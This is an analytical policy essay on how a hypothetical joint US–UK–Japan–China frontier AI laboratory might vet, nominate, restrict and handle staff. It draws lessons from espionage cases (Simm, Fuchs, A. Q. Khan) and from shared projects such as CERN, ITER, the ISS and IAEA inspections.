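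His own government's checks don't seem to have exposed him. He met his handlers several times a year in other EU countries, and Russian diplomats in Estonia took no part. One of those handlers eventually led Western intelligence services to him, according to the Warsaw Institute, a Polish research organisation.

Russia had to recruit Simm and then protect him for thirteen years. If Russia belonged to a joint facility that let each member state vouch for its own staff, it could appoint the official who cleared the Russian staff.

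### The British mission at Los Alamos

Before NATO existed, the United States had already relied on an ally to vet scientists. In August 1943, Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt agreed to work together on the atomic bomb, and nineteen British scientists, including Klaus Fuchs, went to Los Alamos National Laboratory, according to the laboratory's history. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, insisted that Britain clear its scientists first. MI5, Britain's counterintelligence service, had one day to review Fuchs's case, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Spy Who Changed the World*.

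Some MI5 officers who specialised in communist infiltration were already suspicious of Klaus Fuchs, who had joined the German Communist Party before he fled the Nazis in 1933. He had been working on Britain's own bomb project since 1941. *'What did you do to them Klaus?'* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023) describes how he got clearance for that project despite MI5's concerns, after the physicist Rudolf Peierls vouched for him. Britain cleared a significant number of scientists with communist beliefs during the war because it needed them.

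None of these doubts seem to have reached Groves. The British told him that they had cleared every member of the mission, and he accepted this. According to an FBI summary of the case, the Manhattan Project never asked the FBI to investigate Fuchs or any of his British colleagues. The FBI couldn't easily have investigated them on its own initiative, because in April 1943 it had promised the army to leave people on the atomic project alone unless military intelligence asked.

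Fuchs returned to Britain in 1946 and visited the United States in November 1947. By then the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, had taken over the atomic programme from the army. A British official wrote on 22 October to request his clearance, the Commission granted it on 7 November, and Fuchs landed in New York four days later. The FBI found no sign that anyone had even asked it to search for his name.

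Such a search might have been worthwhile. In September 1949, after decoded Soviet messages had pointed to a spy in the British mission, the FBI told MI5 what it knew about Fuchs. His name was in a captured German list of Soviet agents and Communists, and his sister in Massachusetts had married a man who had belonged to the American Communist Party. It isn't clear how much of this the FBI could have found in 1947. Closer surveillance didn't guarantee detection either. MI5 watched Fuchs for several months in 1947 but missed his spying because he had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet contacts.

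The FBI asked about the policy in February 1950, days after Fuchs's arrest, and the Commission's general manager replied that the United States accepted British and Canadian clearances "just as they accept ours". Much of the appeal of home-state vouching comes from this reciprocity, since a government that insists on re-examining an ally's scientists must expect the ally to do the same to its own.

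That March, the FBI made a sensible proposal that the foreign intelligence service hand over a documented report on each scientist, who would also fill in a questionnaire that the FBI could read. The United States could then have seen why Britain trusted Fuchs, and perhaps noticed how little time MI5 had spent on him. Seventy years later, NATO's form still records only the clearance decision, although members may well tell each other more in private.

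Britain also controlled what happened after Fuchs confessed. An FBI agent arrived in London on 3 February 1950 and left on 11 March without having met him. MI5's director explained that British rules prevented outsiders from interviewing a prisoner awaiting trial unless the prisoner requested it. The FBI told the US attorney general that the delays had seriously impaired its search for Fuchs's American contacts. It questioned Fuchs in late May, and he identified his courier from photographs. The two countries were close allies and both wanted to find the rest of the network. A rival government would have good reason to refuse access to a scientist who had been spying on its orders.

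The failure also harmed other scientists. MI5 tapped the phones of several of Fuchs's colleagues, including Peierls, and kept some under surveillance for years. In Washington, Senator John Bricker said the arrest confirmed his view that foreign scientists should never have worked on atomic projects. Because Fuchs's clearance had proved worthless, the United States had reason to doubt all the others Britain had issued in the same way. Partly to win back American trust, Britain introduced "positive vetting", in which investigators look into a person's life instead of only searching their files.

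### A. Q. Khan and the Urenco centrifuges

Urenco's founders seem to have dealt with part of this problem by giving every partner a say in clearing outsiders. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up the company to enrich uranium with gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that can produce fuel for power stations or, with further enrichment, material for bombs. In the founding treaty, reproduced by the Dutch anti-nuclear archive Laka, they promised to follow a common classification policy. A minister told the British parliament in June 1979 that the three governments agreed the security rules and each applied them on its own territory (Hansard, 1979). Anyone from a fourth country needed a joint committee's approval before working on the centrifuges.

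Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in Europe, never got that approval. In May 1972 he joined FDO, a Dutch laboratory that did work for Urenco's Dutch partner. Within a week he was visiting the enrichment plant at Almelo, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005).

The evidence on Khan's clearance is contradictory. Nonproarchive's *Part 1* (2021), which summarises a British government file, says in one place that he wasn't allowed to see anything above Restricted, the lowest level, and in another that he was cleared up to Secret. On either account, a Dutch security officer failed to tell the joint committee about Khan, and the officer's employers later forced him to retire. A British letter from April 1979, described in Nonproarchive's *Pages 6-7 from FCO 96952* (2023), passes on a complaint that the clearance had rested on Khan's intention to apply for Dutch citizenship,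 though he never applied.

Once Khan was inside, nobody seems to have limited what he saw. He spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge, and the laboratory let him take documents home, where his wife helped with the translations. Staff noticed him in the production area with a writing pad. He asked colleagues to photograph centrifuge drawings and offered some of them trips to Pakistan. A secret Dutch report from July 1979, which the radio programme Argos (2004) obtained, concluded that he had been able to gather all the centrifuge knowledge FDO held. He may have seen drawings of the most modern machine of the time.

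Khan may not have arrived as a spy. According to the British file, there were no grounds to think he was collecting information for Pakistan before 1975. Nonproarchive suggests that India's 1974 nuclear test may have changed his mind. If so, even a thorough investigation in 1972 could have missed him, though a second one two years later might have helped. A ban on nationals of rival states might also have missed him. Lists of dangerous countries usually reflect threats that governments already know about, and officials may not have recognised Pakistan as a proliferation risk at the time.

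The Dutch became suspicious of Khan in 1975 and took him off centrifuge work. Later that year he went on holiday to Pakistan and didn't return to his job. Ruud Lubbers, then the Dutch economy minister, said decades later that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to let Khan go so that the agency could follow him, according to Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*. From Pakistan, Khan kept asking staff and contractors for more information, and he could travel to the Netherlands until the scale of the damage became known in 1979.

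Britain and West Germany may have been the last to learn of the breach. Tam Dalyell, a Labour MP, complained in a debate (Hansard, 1979) that people in responsible Dutch positions had apparently known of it for four years without telling their partners. He thought an earlier warning might have alerted Britain when Pakistan began ordering inverters, which control the electricity supply to centrifuges. Dalyell admitted he didn't know whether Dutch ministers knew. But he was right that a partner that learns of a leak four years late has lost its best chance to limit the harm.

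Urenco's joint committee reviewed the rules in 1979 and found them adequate in principle. This finding is defensible, since Khan could not lawfully have worked on the project if the Dutch had followed the rules. The committee therefore focused on enforcement and asked the three countries' security authorities to report regularly on whether people were obeying the rules. The Dutch government sent a version of its findings to parliament in February 1980 and said it deeply regretted what had happened, according to Hansard (1980). The ministries released the original report, the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005), 25 years later. A Dutch court had meanwhile sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison, but he won his appeal because of procedural mistakes.

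### CERN

CERN avoids most of these difficulties because its founding convention requires it to publish its results and to stay out of military work. A physicist who memorises everything she learns there can tell her government only what it could read in a journal. CERN still controls who enters its site, but it doesn't need to know whether an intelligence service has asked her to gather information.

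Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, about 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes took part in CERN's work, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine*. In June 2022, CERN's member states decided to end the cooperation when the existing agreement ran out, and they confirmed the decision in December 2023. CERN (2023) announced that relations with Russian institutions would stop on 30 November 2024. Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024) reports that institute staff could use existing passes until that day, but that CERN issued no new ones.

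CERN's rule was based on employer, not nationality. Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties* reports that fewer than 500 scientists, out of a community of about 17,000, still worked for the affected Russian institutes shortly before the deadline. About 90 Russians had moved to laboratories elsewhere and could continue. A physicist who left Novosibirsk for a job in Bologna could therefore stay, even though her nationality, family and knowledge were unchanged. The rule would be very weak as a security measure, and makes more sense as a way to cut ties with Russian state institutions without punishing individual Russians.

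CERN also kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, which has 16 member countries and is based in Dubna, a town north of Moscow. Several hundred of the 1,000 scientists belonged to it. Its participation continues, according to CERN's *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR*, although restrictions from March 2022 remain. The two organisations no longer hold joint conferences, and their scientists can't sit on each other's committees. Because the distinction depends on whether the employer is international or Russian, a Russian in Dubna can still work on a CERN experiment while one at a Moscow institute can't, although the FSB could approach either just as easily.

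CERN's experience shows how quickly a political break can affect staff, but it is a poor guide for a laboratory with secrets. CERN could give its Russian colleagues more than two years to finish because there was nothing for them to steal. In an AI project, departing staff could use two years' notice to memorise methods, and their government could press them for more.

### ITER

ITER employs Chinese and Russian staff alongside Americans and Europeans on a nuclear site in France. Its founding agreement requires them to be independent of governments, as UN staff must be. Members nominate candidates and ITER chooses whom to hire, but France screens people before they enter the site.

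France's screening of Chinese staff at the ITER fusion project is one of the few cases in which an independent state checks a rival's scientists before they start work. It is a weaker precedent than it looks, because the screening is meant to protect a nuclear site against sabotage and similar dangers, not to keep Chinese engineers from learning about fusion. China joined the project to learn about fusion, and the members share the knowledge it creates.

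ITER's members also divide the manufacturing. Each member contributes mostly components, such as magnets or sections of the reactor vessel, that its own companies build at home. A member can deliver a finished magnet without letting the others into its factory, and can keep to itself the techniques it had before it joined. Russia kept delivering parts after 2022. ITER's best-known failures have been delays and rising costs, some of which arose because parts from different countries didn't fit together properly.

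Work on a large AI model would be difficult to divide similarly. Members could supply chips, buildings and electricity separately, but the people who train the model work on one system and constantly need each other's results.

### The International Space Station

The space station's partners divided the work even more thoroughly. The station has a Russian segment and a segment run by the United States with its European, Japanese and Canadian partners. Under their 1998 agreement, each partner keeps legal control of its own modules and of its own nationals on board. Partners must share only the technical data that the others need to do their jobs safely, and can mark it to restrict its use. Each space agency selects its own astronauts, and the partners then agree on the crews.

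Americans and Russians have lived together on the International Space Station since 2000 without having to clear each other for access to secrets. The arrangement is weakest when one side has to enter the other's facilities. Russian cosmonauts now fly in capsules built by the American company SpaceX and train at its facilities. In late 2025, Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, replaced the cosmonaut Oleg Artemyev a few months before a SpaceX flight. The Insider reported that he had photographed confidential SpaceX material with his phone. Roscosmos said only that he had moved to another job, and nobody has publicly proved the allegation. If it is true, the partners responded by removing one person and continued the crew exchange with another Russian in his seat.

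In September 2025, NASA went beyond the restrictions in the Wolf Amendment of 2011 by barring Chinese nationals from its buildings and computer networks, even if they had valid American visas. China has meanwhile built its own space station.

This contrast is hard to justify by the risk from individual scientists, because Russia also has powerful intelligence services and was at war with a country that the United States was arming. But Russian engines help keep the station in orbit, and American solar panels supply much of its power, so neither side could easily exclude the other. NASA did not depend on China in this way. Members of a joint AI project might likewise tolerate a rival's staff for as long as they depended on what that rival supplied, and exclude them soon afterwards.

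### Inspectors whom a state can refuse

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that governments aren't diverting material to weapons. It hires and vets its own inspectors, but the state they will inspect can reject them. Under the standard agreement, the agency's director tells the government each candidate's name, nationality and qualifications. The government has 30 days to accept or reject the candidate, and it can withdraw its acceptance later. If repeated refusals obstruct inspections, the director can refer the matter to the agency's governing board. States that have signed a stricter additional protocol have three months to object, and any inspector they haven't rejected by then is considered accepted.

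States have a fair reason to want the power to refuse inspectors. An inspector learns where the doors, cameras and storage vaults are, and American intelligence has used UN inspectors in Iraq. But a government can refuse an inspector without showing that the person is a spy. Iran barred 38 inspectors in 2007, after the UN Security Council imposed sanctions. In September 2023 it withdrew its acceptance of several more, and the director of the International Atomic Energy Agency said that Iran had removed about a third of the most experienced inspectors assigned to the country.

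A government that can refuse inspectors gains most by refusing those who understand its programme best. If every member of a joint AI facility could reject individual staff without giving reasons, some would probably use that power to keep out their rivals' most observant engineers.

### Whose staff have worked beside whose secrets

The projects that shared secrets took their staff from friendly countries. The United States let British scientists into Los Alamos, and NATO members share secrets with one another. Urenco's partners were all allies, and Khan got in only because the Dutch ignored the rule meant to exclude people like him. In each case, one person did enormous damage even under these favourable conditions.

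Rivals have worked together at CERN, at ITER and on the International Space Station. In each case, either the partners had already agreed to share the results, or each kept its most valuable knowledge at home. IAEA inspectors are the closest example of a rival's citizens having access to another state's secrets, but they visit under supervision, and the host can refuse to admit them.

None of these bodies has let a rival state's scientists work every day on secrets that the members own together, so the absence of a famous spy case at CERN is no evidence that a laboratory that holds model weights could do without checks. The cases of Simm, Fuchs and Khan do not prove that checks are useless, but the first two show that home-state vouching can fail even when the home state is honest and wants it to work, which a rival state might not.

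| Project | Who checks | Who may refuse a person | What it keeps from whom | How it failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO | The person's own government | The same government; the employing office can limit access | Secrets from staff who don't need them, and from nearly all outsiders | Simm ran Estonia's clearance authority while spying for Russia |
| British mission at Los Alamos | Britain | Britain; the United States could have refused but accepted its word | Secrets from people outside the project | Fuchs passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union |
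| Urenco in the 1970s | The country where the person worked | All three partners, for people from a fourth country | Centrifuge designs from people without approval | The Dutch didn't ask the partners about Khan or warn them promptly |
| CERN | No security clearance | CERN, which now refuses staff of Russian institutes | Little, because it publishes its results | Cooperation with Russian institutes ended in 2024 |
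| ITER | ITER as employer, and France for entry to the site | ITER and France | Members' existing manufacturing techniques from one another | Delays and parts that didn't fit |
| International Space Station | Each space agency, for its own crew | The partners, who agree on crews together | Each partner's technology from the others, beyond what safety requires | Alleged photographs of SpaceX material |
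| IAEA inspections | The IAEA | The inspected state | Sensitive details that inspectors don't need | Iran refused experienced inspectors |

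## What shared staffing with authoritarian states would demand

This section uses the example of a hypothetical laboratory in England where the United States, Britain and Japan agree to build frontier AI with China, the rival authoritarian state. Each country pays a quarter of the cost and expects about 250 of the 1,000 jobs. Published plans for joint AI projects leave most of the laboratory's staffing questions open, so the recommendations below are inferences from past experience with vetting, except where they are attributed to a named plan.

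### Why the members can't copy a national system

The members might start from the rules of the US national laboratories, which are more detailed than anything in the plans for joint projects. But under the Department of Energy's Order 142.3C, only US citizens may approve a foreign scientist's access, and nationals of listed countries need a waiver to supervise cleared staff directly. If these rules applied at a shared laboratory in England, Americans would decide whether British scientists could enter, and a Chinese scientist would need American permission to lead a team that included cleared Americans. Having every member adopt the rules wouldn't make them fair, because an approver would then need all four citizenships.

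American security clearances wouldn't work either. Only US citizens can get them, according to LawAI, an institute that studies AI law. A laboratory that required them would therefore exclude three-quarters of its staff. Even for Americans, a Secret clearance typically takes several months, and the highest levels can take more than a year.

*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) argues that American AI companies can keep recruiting the world's best researchers if they vet people according to risk. That is reasonable for an employer in one country, whose government decides what counts as a risk. In the joint laboratory, the governments would disagree about the main risk, because three would worry mainly about China's intelligence services and China would worry mainly about America's.

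### Who chooses the candidates

If China picks 250 people for 250 jobs, it also decides how many of them are agents. Suppose one in five is an agent, and the laboratory's vetting catches 80 per cent of agents and wrongly flags 16 per cent of everyone else. If the laboratory refuses everyone it flags, it will need about 350 nominees to fill the jobs. It will turn away about 45 honest scientists and still hire about 14 agents.

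The laboratory should advertise its jobs and choose its own staff, as ITER does. Each member would have a target share of the total staff but no right to particular posts, and would nominate at least three candidates for any job it wanted to fill. A determined intelligence service could nominate three agents, but it would still find it harder than Moscow did at the UN to place a chosen person in a chosen post.

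Chinese scientists who have lived abroad for years should be able to apply without Beijing's support. Investigators can learn much more about them than about someone who arrives straight from a state laboratory. Beijing might reasonably object that people who have no plans to return don't represent it. The laboratory could meet this objection by leaving them out of China's 250.

### Who checks them

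Letting each state vouch for its own staff would be cheap, but the other members would then rely on Beijing to clear the people they worry about. Britain, as the host, could instead check all 1,000 people, much as France screens everyone who enters the ITER site.

A thorough British check would give British intelligence files on 250 Chinese scientists that China would not want it to hold. Belfield notes that vetting for a clearance can cover a person's finances, sexual preferences and drug habits. Washington would be just as unwilling to share its own staff's files with a Chinese official. A clearance file could also help a foreign service choose whom to recruit, as Herman Simm's position in Estonia suggests.

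A joint panel that deliberately keeps little information about applicants seems the least bad choice. Each of the four governments would appoint one official to the panel, and the laboratory would employ a small vetting office. The office would confirm degrees, jobs and publications, look up co-authors, and interview referees outside the applicant's home country. Each government would search its own records and tell the panel only whether it objected, and to which kind of access. The office would not ask about sex or drugs, because any of the governments could misuse the answers.

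*AI Security Priorities* recommends several levels of vetting for AI companies, with each level determining which systems and model weights a person can access. The joint laboratory could use the same approach to avoid long delays, letting a new engineer start on work that needs only a light check while the slower searches continue.

The panel would learn less about an American nominee than a US clearance investigation does, and much less still about one from a Chinese state laboratory. To partly make up for this, each government should guarantee in writing that its nominees don't work for its intelligence services. The guarantee would be almost worthless as evidence, but a false one would break the agreement and allow the members to impose a penalty set in advance, such as the loss of 20 posts.

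### Vetoes

Every member will want the power to refuse candidates. Suppose that each of the three democracies independently refuses one in five of China's 250 candidates. Only 128 would get in. If China responded by refusing the same overall share of the democracies' 750 people, 384 of them would remain, and the laboratory would have about half its staff. The losses would probably include the best engineers, because a suspicious government most wants to keep them out.

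Majority voting has the opposite fault. For major decisions, Forethought proposes requiring two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. With four equal members, three would have to agree, so the three democracies could always outvote China. Under Forethought's full plan, the United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes and could decide most ordinary matters, presumably including appointments, by itself.

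A limited number of vetoes would be better than either. Each member might have ten refusals a year that it doesn't have to explain, so governments could block at most 40 people a year this way. After that, a member would have to give its reasons to a board of three judges from countries outside the project. A refusal would normally apply to one kind of access, so someone Japan barred from the weights could still test the finished model.

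The laboratory could also let people start less sensitive jobs while governments have 30 days to object, but nobody should see the weights until the 30 days are over. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* has a similar arrangement, in which a technical body can act quickly but the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

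### Appeals

Vetting this crude would wrongly flag dozens of honest people, so the laboratory needs a way to correct mistakes. The plans for joint AI projects offer little help with this, but the Department of Energy at least sets deadlines. Its officials have 30 days to act on new information about a scientist and, if they suspend her, 45 more days to reach a final decision. The laboratory could adopt both limits and let the scientist put her case to the three judges during the 45 days.

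Secret evidence is the hardest part of vetting staff at a joint laboratory. Suppose American intelligence agencies say that a Chinese engineer met an intelligence officer in Vienna, but won't say how they know. In similar cases, British immigration courts let a security-cleared lawyer see the evidence and argue for the accused person without revealing it to that person. At the joint laboratory, the lawyer would need clearance from the government making the accusation, so the engineer would have little reason to trust the lawyer.

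One compromise is to let laboratories revoke people's access on secret evidence, but not fire them. The engineer would lose access to the training code but keep her salary while the laboratory looked for evidence it could show her. This would leave a real agent on the staff for a while, with less to steal, but an innocent engineer would lose less than most of the professors in the China Initiative did.

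Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that staff who raise safety concerns in an American AI project have a surrogate to represent them, so that they can remain anonymous. A shared laboratory could offer the same help to staff who want to report pressure from their own government.

### Contracts and families

Anyone who works with the model weights or training methods should be an international civil servant, on a contract of at least five years that the home government can't end. Staff on loan could work on evaluation and hardware. China and American companies would both lose some control over their people, and the companies would probably prefer to lend engineers for a year or two.

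Loyalty to a company could also be a problem. LawAI points out that many AI experts hold stock options or similar stakes, which create conflicts of interest when they work for the government. An American engineer with options in an AI company would have a financial reason to pass the laboratory's best methods on to it. The laboratory should make its staff sell such holdings, though some good people would then refuse to come rather than give up a fortune for a temporary job.

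Britain should give staff, their partners and their children the right to live in the country during the contract and for five years afterwards, even if another member objects. China would have to let those families leave. Nobody can move every parent, brother and cousin, so the treaty should also forbid officials to question staff or their relatives about the laboratory's work except through one named office. Officials could still quietly visit a scientist's father, but she could report the visit as a breach of a specific rule, which is easier than accusing her country of espionage.

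Beijing might see the residence offer as an invitation to defect, so it would want something in return. The democracies could promise not to recruit Chinese staff as intelligence sources. Chinese researchers who stayed in Britain could also agree to wait two years before joining a private AI company.

### Four zones

The laboratory should divide its sensitive work into four zones and give each person access only to the zones their job requires. The numbers below are illustrative.

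| Zone | Staff | From China | Main work | Who must approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 20 | 5 | Storing the files and loading them onto the machines | One person from China and one from a democracy |
| Training code and methods | 180 | 45 | Running experiments in separate teams | A colleague from another member, for any change to a large training run |
| Evaluation | 350 | 88 | Sending the model instructions and studying its answers | A colleague from another member, for dangerous tests or large downloads |
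| Hardware | 150 | 37 | Installing and repairing machines | A colleague from another member, whenever someone opens a machine |
| Outside the zones | 300 | 75 | Research for publication, administration | Nobody |

The weights zone admits so few people because any one of them could cause the laboratory to lose everything at once. *AI Security Priorities* cites RAND's 2024 study of weight theft, which lists reducing the number of people with access as one of its priorities. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping the weights at a few sites where another party can verify the protections against insiders. Brundage would want the world to be confident that nobody could remove the weights without a highly visible series of decisions involving many people.

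An ordinary two-person rule would not reassure China, because an American and a British engineer could act together, so one of the two must come from China. But with only five Chinese staff in the zone, a flu outbreak or an order from Beijing could stop the work. The laboratory would need trained reserves. It should also let any one person stop the machines, but require a mixed pair to restart them or move a file.

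Under Forethought's two-thirds rule, the three democracies could unlock the stored weights without China. If all four members had to agree, any one of them could freeze the project during an unrelated dispute. A compromise would be to require China and any two democracies, so that China would still have a veto but no single democracy would.

All of these rules should apply to everyone, regardless of nationality. In October 2026, the FBI arrested a Saudi engineer at OpenAI for allegedly planting a recording device in the company's headquarters, as Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues (2026) reported in *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies*. No court has tested the allegation. The engineer had a green card and had lived in the United States for more than a decade. The GATE Act would not have kept him out of a national laboratory, because it exempts permanent residents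 and doesn't list Saudi Arabia.

The case also shows that computer logs don't detect microphones, so guards would have to search rooms and bags, including the director's. Each member should hold its own copy of the logs so that nobody could alter them unnoticed, but the entries would have to leave out details that would reveal another team's methods.

Even with these precautions, the weights would not be safe when the laboratory opened. *AI Security Priorities* estimates that an AI company could reach RAND's third security level in about a year and the fourth in two to three years. The fifth, meant to stop the most capable states, would take at least five years and need active help from national security agencies, but at the joint laboratory, one member's agencies would be among the likely attackers. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), leading AI companies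 have acknowledged that they can't yet defend against sophisticated insiders working with a state's intelligence service. For its first few years, the laboratory should train only models whose theft its members could tolerate.

### Going home

Most Chinese secondees will leave after a few years, as will some of the permanent staff. The laboratory can't erase what they know, but it can keep them out of the methods zone for their last months so that their knowledge is partly out of date when they leave. If better methods still halve the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months, a researcher who spends her last eight months outside the zone will take home methods that need about twice as much computing power as the latest ones. She would spend more than an eighth of a five-year contract away from the laboratory's main work. The rule should apply to Americans too, since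 they might return to a competing company.

### Breaches of trust and trials

The laboratory needs to distinguish disclosure errors from theft. Someone who forgot to declare an unpaid post at a Chinese university should have a month to correct the record without punishment. If a staff member copies training code, the laboratory should revoke all of that person's access within the hour, before it determines who was behind the copying.

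A trial would be harder to arrange. UN staff are immune from prosecution for their official acts, but not for spying. In August 1986, the FBI arrested Gennadi Zakharov, a Soviet physicist on the UN staff, on espionage charges. A week later, the KGB arrested Nicholas Daniloff, an American journalist in Moscow. Both men were home by early October. If British police arrested a Chinese engineer at the laboratory, China could respond by arresting British business people in Shanghai.

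The treaty should say that stealing weights or methods is never an official act and that only British courts may try it. The United States would give up its right to prosecute such thefts, and China would accept that a foreign court might imprison one of its scientists. China would also promise not to prosecute its staff at home for sharing what the project allowed them to share. Otherwise they might fear being prosecuted like the Russian physicists who worked with European partners.

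Nobody could force Beijing to keep that promise. But each breach would make other Chinese scientists less willing to speak to their colleagues, and the laboratory could measure the effect fairly quickly in the quality of their work.

### War between members

A war over Taiwan, for example, would put the United States and China on opposite sides while their engineers were working in the same laboratory. CERN gave Russian institutes more than two years' notice before ending cooperation, but in a war the laboratory's members might have only hours.

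Forethought proposes switches that would let the leaders of every founding country shut down the data centres, mainly to stop the United States from seizing the project. China is not a founder under that plan, but in this laboratory it would need a switch too. Otherwise Britain, which has the buildings, could lock China out and keep the model for the democracies.

The shutdown switch should stop the machines without deleting anything, because a member that had fallen behind might be tempted to use it to destroy the shared model. Running the working copies could require fresh approval from China and two democracies every 30 days. If war broke out and nobody renewed the approval, the machines would stay off and each member would have only an encrypted file it couldn't open alone. This arrangement would depend on hardware that Britain couldn't bypass even with months of undisturbed access, and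 no one has yet shown that such hardware would resist that long.

Chinese staff should have the right to go home within 72 hours, and those who want to stay should be able to say so privately. Britain would have to let people leave even if they knew valuable methods. It might well refuse, and the treaty would have no court that could make it comply in time. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that an AI project prepare detailed responses to military threats and stolen weights. The members of a joint project should rehearse these responses together before the first large training run.

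Both sides would have to give something up at nearly every step.

| Decision | What the democracies would accept | What China would accept | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomination | A guaranteed share of Chinese staff | The laboratory chooses among its candidates | Inference from ITER and the UN |
| Checks | Thinner files than a national clearance requires | Foreign agencies search their records for its scientists | Access levels from *AI Security Priorities*; the joint panel is inference |
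| Vetoes and appeals | Some people they distrust keep their jobs | Some of its people lose access on evidence it can't see | Deadlines from the Department of Energy; the rest is inference |
| Contracts and families | No recruiting of Chinese staff as sources | No control over renewals, and families may leave | Inference from the UN |
| Weights | China can block any unlocking | It can't unlock or copy them alone | Shared keys from Forethought; China's veto is inference |
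| Departure and trial | Many skills go to China | British courts may try its citizens | Inference |
| War | They lose the use of the model | It loses the use of the model, and some staff may not return | Switches from Forethought; the rest is inference |

### Export law

American export law could prevent the laboratory from opening. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as a deemed export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how this rule applies to AI. Giving an employee direct use of model weights is probably a release, but letting someone prompt the model and read its answers probably isn't, because that person never sees the weights or the code. The law applies a similar rule abroad, so an American who showed controlled code to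 a Chinese colleague in England could be exporting it to China.

The zones would therefore also differ legally. The 88 Chinese staff in evaluation might not need licences. The five in the weights zone probably would if the United States controlled the weights, and the 45 who worked on training code might too.

Events in June 2026 made even the evaluation zone look uncertain. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from the rest at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

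Two weeks later, a second letter exempted a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the requirement for one of the models, Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

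Mayer Brown doubts the legal basis for the first letter. In advisory opinions since 2009, the department had held that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. It had also never required a licence for all foreign persons on these grounds. One of Anthropic's customers sued. But a joint laboratory could not wait for a court ruling, since a similar letter could shut out most of its staff overnight. The members would need an exemption passed by Congress, because a later administration could easily cancel one granted only by letter.

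The computers are also a problem. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that Washington wants to stop users from evading its restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule might apply to a laboratory owned by four governments, even though it is not a Chinese company, if Alibaba lent it engineers and ran experiments on its machines.

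### Secrecy law in Britain and China

Britain's National Security Act 2023 allows life imprisonment for someone who passes protected information to a foreign power in a way that harms British interests. The laboratory would want its Chinese staff to tell Beijing when large training runs took place, because these reports would reassure their government. An engineer who did so without an explicit exemption might be taking a legal risk. British law would need to list what staff may report home, and the list should be short enough to remember.

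Under the state secrets law that China revised in 2024, people who handle secrets need permission to travel abroad, and restrictions continue for a time after they leave such work. A scientist from a state AI laboratory might therefore be unable to join a shared facility. If she did join, Chinese officials could later decide that a method she had explained to a Japanese colleague was secret. China should therefore give each scientist a written release before she arrives, stating which earlier work she may discuss.

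China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids people in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or police without official approval. If a stolen file turned up on a server in Shenzhen, British investigators might never see the evidence. The members could agree on joint investigations in advance, but Beijing would still control the server. This is a good reason to base penalties on the laboratory's own logs.

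### When AI systems do more of the research

As AI systems take over more experiments and coding, the laboratory might need far fewer people near its secrets. If the 14 undetected agents are spread randomly among the 250 Chinese staff, 50 of whom work in the weights and methods zones, the chance that at least one agent works in those zones is about 95 per cent. If automation cut the two zones from 200 people to 50, with 12 of them from China, the chance would fall to about 50 per cent. A competent intelligence service would try to place its agents in those zones, so the real improvement would be smaller.

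Each remaining person could also do much more harm. An engineer who directs hundreds of AI agents can have them read and summarise every team's code within hours, so dividing methods among teams would protect very little. The laboratory should give an AI agent no more access than the person directing it has, and record its actions under that person's name. Hastings-Woodhouse would have the project's board set limits on what automated systems may do, with closer oversight as they speed up the research.

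Automation would also reduce the number of people involved in AI development, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns would make staff less useful for detecting violations. The paper says people may still lead organisations, maintain data centres and oversee how AI systems operate. China would probably do better to ask for some of those jobs than for a fixed share of the researchers.

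### Cheaper alternatives

The members could set up a joint evaluation centre, which would involve much less sharing than a joint laboratory. Each country would keep training its own models and send them to England for testing. Perhaps 40 Chinese scientists would work there beside colleagues from the other members. They would learn what the models could do, but not how anyone had trained them.

Some contact of this kind already takes place. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a delegation from Concordia AI, an AI safety group in Beijing, briefed staff at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October 2026. A briefing is much more limited than a shared test centre, but neither side had to clear the other's scientists for access to secrets.

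An evaluation centre would still need to limit how many of a model's answers evaluators could take away, because they could use those answers to copy the model's abilities. The Harvard Law Review notes that Anthropic has warned that Chinese AI companies such as DeepSeek copied abilities from its models by asking them huge numbers of questions. A member could also withhold its strongest model and submit a weaker one, and the evaluators would have no way of discovering this.

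Inspectors could look for hidden models without holding research posts. Under the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a council initially made up of the United States and China would approve inspections of suspected violations. Both countries would have to trust a process that either might be able to obstruct. The US Department of Energy already accommodates some foreign inspectors by exempting agreed IAEA inspections from its order on foreign access.

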